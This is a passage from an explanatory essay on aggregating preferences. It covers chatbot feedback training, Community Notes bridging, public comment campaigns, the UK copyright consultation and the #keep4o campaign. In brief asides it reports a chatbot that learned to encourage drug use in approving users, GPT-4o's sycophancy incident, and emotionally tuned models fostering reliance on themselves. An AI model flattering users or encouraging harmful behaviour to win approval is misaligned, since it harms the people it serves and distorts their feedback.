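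The method gives unbiased results if it correctly estimates how likely users are to copy an answer they like. Those estimates are hard to check, because if users copy 10 percent of answers, they may like 20 percent and copy half of those, or like half and copy a fifth of those. In tests, the method produced more accurate reward models than its rivals, but the feedback was simulated.

### Duplicate answers and dishonest raters

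Ratings can also mislead when the answers compared are too similar. Standard training ranks answers roughly by their average chance of beating the others. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 70 percent and B to C 80 percent. The average is 65 percent for A and 60 percent for B, so A ranks higher. Adding two near-copies of C to the dataset raises the averages to 67.5 percent for A and 70 percent for B, so B now ranks higher even though nobody has changed their mind. A user who keeps asking for the same kind of thing could add such copies without meaning to.

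Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give each answer less weight the more it resembles others, so the three versions of C count for about as much as one. They prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the scores. In a test with language models as annotators, adding copies shifted the standard method's scores significantly more than theirs. Their method doesn't correct for duplicate ratings, so in the 10,000-user example, which has only two styles, style Y would still win by 3,000 to 95.

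Raters may also lie about what they want. Suppose five people state their ideal length for an answer, and the chatbot uses the average. Four of them want 100, 120, 150 and 160 words, and the fifth wants 400. If everyone is honest, the average is 186. But if the fifth person asks for 1,470 words, the average rises to 400, the length they wanted. The median, the middle value, is 150 in both cases, so exaggerating achieves nothing. A median rule gives people less reason to lie, but it doesn't account for how much the fifth person may have needed a 400-word answer.

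Training a chatbot involves many qualities besides length, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method that removes the incentive to lie can then fall far short of the best result. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. The paper shows that existing methods fail this test, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can ruin the result for everyone by overstating a preference about something the others don't care about. But with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method may deliver only 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit.

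According to a classic theorem, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or only choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can have disastrous results. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use an approximately strategyproof method, meaning that raters can gain only a little by lying. It learns a separate set of preferences for each rater, takes the median preference for each feature of the answers, and uses cautious estimates where there is little data. Under certain assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as the data grow.

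They also assume that the raters represent the whole population and that each judges the same number of examples. A median applied to the 395 volunteers would favour style Y, because 300 of them honestly prefer it.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Under a cap, 300 votes from one close-knit group count the same as 300 votes from people who have little in common. A bridging rule gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

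The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Everyone on X can see a note once it passes the test. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, set out the model behind it:

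predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level is how favourably people rate notes overall, and leniency is how generous one rater is compared with others. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a few ratings don't produce extreme estimates. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without asking anyone about their politics.

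In this invented example, 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1. The general level is 0.2, everyone is equally lenient, and the calculation leaves out the penalty.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Estimated helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Estimated viewpoint of the note | −0.5 | 0 |

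Note P has the higher average, but viewpoint explains much of its support. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the 90 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the 10. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic test as a helpfulness above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, so note Q passes and note P doesn't. Meta, Facebook's owner, has adopted the same principle. According to its *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

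This is a demanding measure of breadth, but it doesn't measure truth. If note P is correct and the 10 reject it because it embarrasses their side, the note stays hidden.

Once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every rater equal influence over a note's helpfulness. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to people whose ratings, after those adjustments, closely follow the estimated quality of notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on widely rated notes. It also held up better under simulated attacks. But the quality estimates come from the same raters, so someone who correctly spots an error that most others miss could lose influence.

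*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a similar check for chatbots. A company shows users pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users choose roughly at random, so the company can filter out ratings from users who seem careless. But users who sincerely prefer an older model, as many defenders of GPT-4o did, might seem careless too.

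#### Polis and the power of small groups

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses a simpler bridging formula. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software sorts participants into two to five groups with similar voting patterns. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it then estimates each group's support for a statement:

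estimated support = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number of votes)

It multiplies these figures across the groups. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. Suppose a chatbot company consults two groups, in which 98 and 8 people vote:

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers should always be short | 94 of 98 | 0 of 8 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
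| Answers should start with a summary and offer more detail | 74 of 98 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 |

The first statement has the support of 89 percent of voters and the second only 75 percent, but the second scores far higher. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the formula as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, because even one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well. A vote to disagree doesn't record how much someone minds, so the group has this power whether its members care deeply or only slightly.

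The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose statement S has 90 percent support in group A and 50 percent in group B, while statement T has 65 and 70 percent. Multiplying the support levels across groups, T wins by 0.455 to 0.450. If the software splits group A into two groups with identical views, S wins by 0.405 to 0.296, although nobody has changed a vote.

Polis gives people with little time less of a say. Participants can vote on as many statements as they like, and some cast hundreds or thousands of votes, but the software removes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven. Small and colleagues set this minimum because people with few votes would otherwise clump together in the middle of the opinion map. But their views may also be the hardest to get.

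Neither style in the 10,000-user example would pass a bridging rule. If the 95 and the 300 formed two groups and each voted for its own style, X would score about 0.003 and Y about 0.010. The rule is useful when somebody has proposed a third style that both groups can accept, but it offers little help when the company has only X and Y to choose from.

### How bridging works when few people take part

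Community Notes publishes its data and software, so researchers can check how well bridging works when participation is unequal. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined 1.8 million notes and found that the most active 10 percent of authors had written 58 percent of them. Only 11.5 percent of notes reached agreement, and notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, by which time many people had already read the post.

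Ratings are also unevenly distributed. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) and found that 20 percent of raters had given about 80 percent of the ratings. The model uses only one rating from each person for each note, but a hyperactive rater can still take part in thousands of decisions.

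The busiest tenth of raters were also more sharply divided politically than the rest. Nudo and colleagues inferred people's leanings from whether they approved of notes correcting Democrats or notes correcting Republicans, so someone who accurately approved many corrections of one party's false posts would also look partisan.

To find out how much these raters matter, the researchers reran the Community Notes software without them. When they removed the ten most active people, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes, or 3 percent, lost that status, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" rating. When they removed the 10,000 most active, the overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes, meaning the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in either, fell to 69 percent. Those 10,000 people make up about 0.8 percent of all raters. The paper gives the share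 as roughly 0.007 percent, which is about 100 times too small.

The simulation shows that the outcome for thousands of notes depends on a few people, but it is weaker evidence that those people distort the outcome. Nudo and colleagues do not report removing the same number of ratings at random for comparison, and notes close to the threshold might change status after losing almost any ratings. Other people might also have rated more notes if the busiest raters had been absent. And the 4,587 notes disappeared because they no longer had enough agreement without these raters, so hyperactive people were helping to get corrections published. Demoting frequent posters on Bluesky had a similar drawback.

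Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much the most active raters contribute or giving their contributions less weight. That could make the outcome depend less on a few people, but it would also leave more notes without enough ratings unless others rate more.

A shortage of ratings seems to be a large part of the problem. Truong and colleagues tested X's software on simulated notes and raters, so they knew which notes were actually helpful. When each of 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, the software left only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones unpublished. When the simulated ratings were about as sparse and uneven as those on X, with an average of 92 per note, it left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished in every scenario.

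Sabotage made matters much worse. If about 12 percent of the simulated raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the software published none of those notes, even though the saboteurs didn't coordinate. X's filter, which removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts, worked well against small numbers of saboteurs, but larger numbers shifted the verdicts and so passed the filter.

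Real saboteurs may be rarer than that across the whole system, but they can concentrate on one note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy-minded Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss, but journalists found at least 20 other such requests from this channel or another.

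#### When AI writes the notes

In 2025, X began to let people run AI accounts that write notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, but 13.9 percent of those that became visible. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

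This is extreme concentration by the usual measure, but these accounts only supply notes, and human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human ones. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". A strict cap on notes per author would have removed many corrections that people with different viewpoints found helpful.

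The eight accounts have power over what gets corrected. Indicator found that their languages and topics reflect how their operators set them up. They also compete with human writers for raters' scarce attention, and most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. A bridging rule checks whether a note has broad support, which doesn't show whether a different author would have written about something more important.

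#### Bridging for chatbots

To train a chatbot this way, a developer would need many people to rate the same answers, because the model learns viewpoints from overlapping ratings. Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely overlap, but the developer could show a common set of answers to thousands of users and use their ratings to find styles that different groups like. The developer would still have to persuade a wide range of people to take part. With only a few frequent raters from each group, it could mistake their agreement for agreement among all users.

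### A different answer for each user

Personalisation means learning what each user prefers and adapting answers to it, so that people don't have to choose a style in the settings. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another. If the chatbot always gives the more popular answer, 49 percent are always unhappy. If it alternates in proportion to the answers' popularity, everyone is unhappy about half the time. If it knows who is asking, it can give each person the answer they prefer.

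They describe a way to do this without training a separate model for each person:

1. The developer trains a reward model on many people's choices, with a label that shows which choices came from the same person.
2. The model learns a set of features that explain people's preferences in general. Real features may have no simple name, but two of them could be brevity and warmth.
3. It scores an answer for a particular user by multiplying each feature by that user's weight for it and adding up the results.
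4. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and the system learns only the weights, which takes a few examples.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.3 for brevity and 0.9 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth gives the first answer 0.94 and the second 0.48. A user with the opposite weights gives them 0.38 and 0.96. Barreto and colleagues found that their method helped most with many raters who disagreed a lot. When people largely agree, a single shared model is simpler and needs less data.

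*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personalisation should become the normal approach. Gârbacea writes that it can give people with unusual preferences much better service without making it worse for the majority. For matters of taste, this is a strong argument. Personalisation also reduces the influence of frequent raters, because someone who rates 1,000 warm answers mainly makes their own chatbot warmer.

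But frequent raters still influence which features the model learns in step 2. If very few screen reader users give ratings, the model may have no feature for layouts that work well when read aloud by software. The weights in step 4 then can't represent a preference for such layouts, no matter how many examples a new user supplies.

Silent users also remain a problem. In the 10,000-user example, 9,605 people gave no ratings, so the system has no examples to learn their weights from and gives them the default style. If the company trains the default on the volunteered ratings, it will be style Y, which 9,405 of these users like less. The company could instead learn from their messages, or ask each new user to choose between two sample answers. If people answered it, that one question would help silent users more than any of the formulas for counting clicks.

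Other decisions need a common answer. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values in place or make them easier to manipulate. She proposes adapting AI to individuals only within safety limits that apply to everyone. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use only in the users who approved of it, which shows why such limits matter.

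Someone has to set those limits, and the same limits have to apply to every user. A rule against encouraging drug use would protect few people if those most drawn to drugs could switch it off. Some limits also protect people who aren't users, such as the target of a false accusation that a chatbot helps someone write. That person may have more at stake than anyone in the conversation but can't rate the chatbot's answer.

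## Public comments and user campaigns

A novelist whose books helped train a chatbot, or a person the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, may never rate its answers. Both can still send written comments to a government that is deciding what AI companies may do. Governments invited such comments long before chatbots existed, and US law sets out what officials must do with them.

### Reasons instead of votes

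A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it issues a binding regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, anyone may send "data, views, or arguments", and the agency must consider the "relevant matter presented", as ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains. (ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises agencies on procedure.) Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments and can review whether it arbitrarily ignored them.

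None of this requires officials to count comments. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), an earlier committee draft, describes commenting as "not a vote or referendum" and treats the information in comments as more important than their number.

Suppose an agency proposes requiring a doctor to check every AI diagnosis within an hour. An advocacy group persuades 40,000 people to send the same letter in support. One rural hospital replies that it has no doctor on site at night and encloses its staffing records. The letters show that many people want a safeguard, which the agency probably knew. The hospital's comment reveals a problem the agency may have missed. The agency could keep the rule but add an exception for small hospitals at night.

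The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies use software to group duplicate comments and encourage campaigns to send one comment with many signatures. A campaign of 40,000 identical letters would then become one argument with 40,000 supporters. This is stricter than a per-person cap, which would still count each letter separately.

The Center for Progressive Reform objects that comments in mass campaigns usually give detailed reasons, not just yes-or-no votes. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, so using someone else's wording is a poor reason to dismiss an ordinary person's letter. The Center also argues that elections can't settle every regulatory question, because candidates don't foresee them all, and that comments can show what the public thinks.

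The point about borrowed wording is fair, but a reason doesn't become more convincing when 40,000 people repeat it. Their number could matter where a rule depends on a value judgment, such as how much risk is acceptable, but the people who answer a campaign's appeal are a poor sample of the public.

### Do officials count anyway?

The evidence suggests that federal officials mostly don't decide by counting comments. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to the vast majority of mass comment campaigns, but that its final rules showed little consistency with what the campaigns had asked for. A later analysis of 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings found that the rules generally didn't match the changes requested in other comments either, though this was clearest for campaigns.

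Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined individual requirements within EPA rules, such as a deadline or a pollution limit. If officials treated comments as votes, they should revise a requirement more often when people oppose it. The agency revised 62.3 percent of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test is rough because a single opponent was enough to put a requirement in the first group, and many requirements may have been in both groups. It therefore can't show what happens when opponents far outnumber supporters.

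Requirements that drew at least five commenters changed more often than others (69.0 percent versus 51.5 percent). The pattern was much less clear when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, so it may not mean that attention leads to revision. Perhaps people comment most on the proposals that an agency is going to rework anyway. Most revisions affected requirements that no commenter had addressed.

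Good arguments do seem to influence agencies. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US regulations and used language models to link them to changes in the rules. Agencies adopted the wording of 10.8 percent of the comments linked to modified requirements and the substance of another 11.8 percent. For requirements added after the proposal, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. These percentages cover only comments that the software matched to a changed or new requirement, so they are not the odds for an average comment. Human reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the cases that the software had classed as direct borrowing.

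Reading comments for their reasons also introduces bias, because some people are much better placed to give reasons in a form that officials can use. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63 percent of industry's comments were mainly about economic costs and 67 percent of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority, two subjects that agencies must address. Individuals spread their comments over many subjects. Fan and Yao argue that much of the inequality arises before officials read anything, because it takes time and expertise to find the requirement that matters in a 200-page proposal.

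Using length to filter comments for quality can make this worse. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite, gathered comments on US policies related to AI and excluded those shorter than two pages as unlikely to be substantive. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80 percent of them from individuals and most of the rest form letters. The filter may be reasonable in a study of citations, but an agency that used it could lose a nurse's three-sentence account of an AI system that gave the wrong dose.

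### Twenty-two million comments, mostly fake

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received a record of more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

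Both sides produced fake comments. On the side of repeal, large broadband companies paid more than $4 million to marketing firms called lead generators, which supplied 8.5 million fake comments for roughly 50 cents each. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. On the other side, a single college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That is almost twice the total number of genuine comments.

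Limiting each name to one comment would not have stopped the fake comments, because they were submitted under other people's names or invented ones. Millions of them represented no preference, unlike the airport complaints in earlier examples, which at least came from people willing to complain.

The FCC's repeal of the rules doesn't show that the fake comments worked, because its chairman already favoured repeal and there were about as many fakes on the other side. The agency's decision cited some comments by identification number, which is unusual, and a researcher later recovered about 1,200 links between these comments and the agency's replies. Reading for arguments gave the FCC some protection against fake volume, which journalists and politicians lacked when they quoted the totals as public opinion. Officials still had to find the arguments among millions of worthless entries.

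### Comments written with AI

Software that groups duplicate comments looks for shared wording, so it can miss an argument that a language model has phrased in thousands of different ways. A California case shows how hard it then is to establish what happened. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in the Los Angeles area, voted 7 to 5 against proposed rules on cleaner heating. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten, according to Canary Media. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver the emails.

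The agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, Planning Magazine reported. These replies don't show that 60 percent of the 20,000 comments were false, because people who discover that somebody has used their name may be more likely to reply than people who remember sending an email. The agency told Government Technology that it had too few replies to draw a firm conclusion, and it didn't establish that AI had written the comments.

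The Los Angeles Times, which uncovered the campaign, reported that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board. If two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, the rules would have passed. Some board members are elected officials, who have more reason than federal civil servants to treat 20,000 emails as a sign of how people will vote.

AI may also change what comments contain. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared their comments with those people had written. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one made by a real commenter.

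| | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Points that recommended modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Points that opposed it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Arguments about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguments from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Most of the models' output also agreed least often with labour unions, whose comments were largely about safety. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter didn't eliminate the gap. These models are older than the best ones now in use, so the exact figures may be out of date. But no model can accurately report what happened to a particular worker on a particular machine unless the worker mentions it. Someone who asks for a comment "against this rule" and sends the result may therefore leave out the facts that the agency lacks.

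People who supply those facts and ask AI only for help with the writing could benefit a great deal, since many people find it hard to describe a problem in a form that officials can use. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, acknowledges that AI has made it easier for people to take part. The South Coast agency has considered requiring commenters to verify that they are human. That would make it harder to send comments in other people's names, but it would not stop 20,000 real people from sending AI-written variations on one argument.

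### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the UK government asked for views on whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on copyright works. It offered four options and said it preferred option 3. The table combines the results for online responses from the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) with the later results, which include emails, from its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

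| Option | Online responses | Including emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow training on copyright works without an opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Allow training unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency | 3% | 3% |

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. The two sets of percentages differ because officials first counted only the options people ticked online, then tried to identify the preferences in the emails. If the later percentages cover all responses, roughly 30 percent of the emails favoured option 1 and about as many favoured option 0. These two options are closer than they look, because many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted help enforcing it, such as a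 duty on developers to disclose their training data.

More than 3,000 responses followed templates that organisations or individuals had circulated, but option 1 would have had a majority without them. Even if all 3,000 had backed option 1 and the government had discarded them, it would still have had about 74 percent of the rest.

About 80 officials read the responses, without using AI, and recorded the arguments as well as the preferences. The arguments mattered because people opposed option 3 for conflicting reasons. Creators feared that opting out would be impractical, especially for individuals whose work appears on many websites. Several AI developers feared that opting out would be so easy that little useful material would remain. A count of opponents groups them together, although most of those developers wanted option 2, which creators liked even less than option 3.

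#### What the government did

In 2025 ministers met with creative businesses, AI companies and academics, and set up expert groups on transparency, licensing, technical standards and support for creators. The consultation overlapped with a dispute in Parliament over a data bill, and the resulting act required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

In that report, the government dropped option 3 as its preferred policy, citing the strength of opposition, gaps in the evidence and developments in other countries. But it did not adopt option 1 either. It proposed to leave the law on models trained abroad unchanged for now, to stay out of the licensing market, and to work on best practice for transparency instead of immediately creating a legal duty. For the time being, this leaves the UK close to option 0, which 10 percent of respondents supported.

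The responses therefore seem to have helped stop a policy without determining what should replace it. How much they contributed is uncertain, because pressure on the same question also came from members of Parliament, industry groups and court cases. Officials can also defend the result by the standard for US comments, because the responses contained strong reasons to doubt that an opt-out would work but less evidence about how stricter rules would affect businesses that rely on foreign AI models.

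Creators had gained little more by the autumn. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) to ask which department was in charge of AI and copyright, and when a consultation on digital imitations of people, due that summer, would begin.

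#### What 88 percent does not show

Of the about 10,100 people and organisations that chose to fill in an online survey, 3 percent, or roughly 300, agreed with the government. TechRadar's headline described this as just 3 percent of "the public", but the consultation can't show what share of the British public would agree, because most people never took part. The government itself said the result partly reflected the large response from creators. Most responses from the creative industries favoured compulsory licences, while most from the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3.

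Counting responses can also understate support. In its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*, the British Copyright Council claims to speak for more than 500,000 creators and performers, but the submission counts as one response. Treating it as one person's opinion would be as misleading as assuming that every member agrees with it. The same applies to a submission from a technology association that represents hundreds of firms.

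The high turnout among creators is still good evidence that many of them feel threatened. They fear for their income, which is a serious interest by Scanlon's standard. A photographer whose pictures help train a competing image generator has more at stake than someone who occasionally uses the generator to make a birthday card. This is a reason to consider the photographer's arguments closely, but it doesn't show that creators would lose more in total than everyone else would gain.

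People who would benefit from cheaper medical or translation tools in five years have little reason to answer a long consultation on copyright, and may not know that the rules affect such tools. Olson's theory would predict their silence even if they cared, so it is weak evidence that they don't. Nor is it evidence that they support the AI companies, since many of them also value books and music and might side with the creators if asked.

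The White House collected more than 10,000 comments for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, a similar number to the UK's. It asked an open question about priorities instead of offering a list of options, so the comments don't produce a headline figure like 88 percent. An open question can bring up ideas the government hasn't considered, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the final plan reflects the comments. Because the plan was a policy statement and not a regulation, officials also didn't have the same legal duty to answer significant comments.

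### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days. No law required OpenAI to consult anyone first. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later said some users had needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

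On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the protesters' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that these models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

#### How small was the group?

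The 0.1 percent figure is a better measure of breadth than a count of posts, but it probably understates how many people wanted the model. Only paying subscribers could choose which model to use (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If 5 percent of users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had a choice. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. The share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

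Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, when only one user in a thousand still chose GPT-4o, which had once been everyone's default. A company that judged the model's popularity by the number of posts would have thought demand was growing.

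#### Why they wanted it back

Wu used a language model to classify the reasons in the posts. About 40 percent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason, and many gave two. The last column lists ways a company might respond to each reason and is not part of Wu's study.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% | Gradual change and other sources of support |
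| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | Better settings in the new model |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Notice, an explanation and a chance to object |
| No adequate replacement | 28% | Keep both models until the new one improves |
| Public value and ethics | 25% | A general policy on retiring models |
| Personal help with work, study or creative projects | 11% | Time and tools to move the work |

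The table shows shares of posts, not people, so a few prolific accounts could have raised any of them. People who campaign in public may also choose the reasons they expect others to respect. Still, with these shares, it is hard to describe the whole movement as grief over a lost companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading it as a grief reaction driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That may fit many of the posts about relationships, but someone who writes that the new model gives them worse help is making a claim about capability. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest, covers both practical dependence and emotional attachment.

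#### When the attachment may be part of the harm

OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is right, the emotional reliance that OpenAI wanted to reduce partly caused the protest. An earlier version of GPT-4o had already caused the sycophancy incident of April 2025.

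No method of measuring intensity shows whether a chatbot is good for the people who want to keep it. Someone who has stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company might have a sincere and strong preference for keeping it, and might donate money, write letters or spend all their credits in a quadratic vote to do so. To learn whether the chatbot was good for its users, researchers would have to follow the same people for some months after the model disappeared and ask about their sleep, work and friendships as well as their feelings about OpenAI.

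The argument is also convenient for OpenAI, which built the warm model, sold subscriptions to people who liked it and then decided which kinds of reliance were unhealthy. An OpenAI employee publicly wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", which can't have reassured users that the company was weighing their interests fairly. Strong attachment isn't by itself evidence of harm, and some of these users may have been lonely before they started using ChatGPT.

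The 0.1 percent of users in the GPT-4o case only wanted to keep the model as an option, which would not have changed anyone else's answers. If they had wanted to impose it on everyone, a utilitarian would have required them to have, on average, more than 999 times as much at stake as each of the other users. Keeping it as an option would have harmed other users only indirectly. OpenAI said that retiring the model would let it focus on the ones most people use, but it didn't say how much money or staff time this would save. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the minority lost more than the majority gained.

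Defenders of equal counting have little reason to object to a harmless option that few people use, because their principle applies to rules that bind everyone, such as a limit on what any model may say to a user in crisis. OpenAI introduced a similar measure in September 2025, when ChatGPT began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Many protesters resented the switching, but it was aimed at the conversations where harm was most likely and left GPT-4o available to people who used it to write stories.

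Even users with no claim to keep GPT-4o forever could expect fair warning of its retirement. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice in 2026, although they had known since August that it wanted to retire the model. It had announced the retirement of its GPT-5 models three months ahead. Any users who had become unhealthily dependent on GPT-4o needed at least as much time as the users of GPT-5.

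## Panels chosen to represent the public

The UK's consultation on copyright and AI couldn't show what the British public wanted, because most people didn't take part. To find out, organisers have to decide whose views they need and recruit a sample of those people instead of relying on volunteers. They then explain the question to the sample and ask for a judgement. This gives people who have never pressed a feedback button as much say as those who press it often.

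### Selection by lot

Governments mostly use such panels as citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional changes, and Brussels and Paris now have permanent assemblies.

Organisers usually choose the members by lot, a method called sortition, but not everyone they invite will take part. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite a large number of people, and those who accept form a pool, which is typically very different from the population. An algorithm then picks from the pool a panel that meets quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education.

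Suppose 40 percent of a town's adults have degrees and the organisers want a panel of 100. Of the 1,000 people who accept the invitation, 700 are graduates. The quotas require 40 graduates and 60 others, so a graduate in the pool has a 5.7 percent chance of selection (40 in 700) and anyone else has a 20 percent chance (60 in 300). The panel will have the right share of graduates. But quotas, like reweighting, correct only for what the organisers can observe, and the 300 non-graduates who accepted may have more free time, or more trust in officials, than the non-graduates who declined.

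Refusals can be very common. In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran a weekend of online discussions about chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part. If the organisers had invited everyone interested, about 13 percent of the interviewees would have taken part at that rate. The interviewees had also already volunteered for YouGov's surveys. Still, a person's opinion of chatbots probably affects their willingness to spend a weekend in video discussions less than it affects their urge to press thumbs down.

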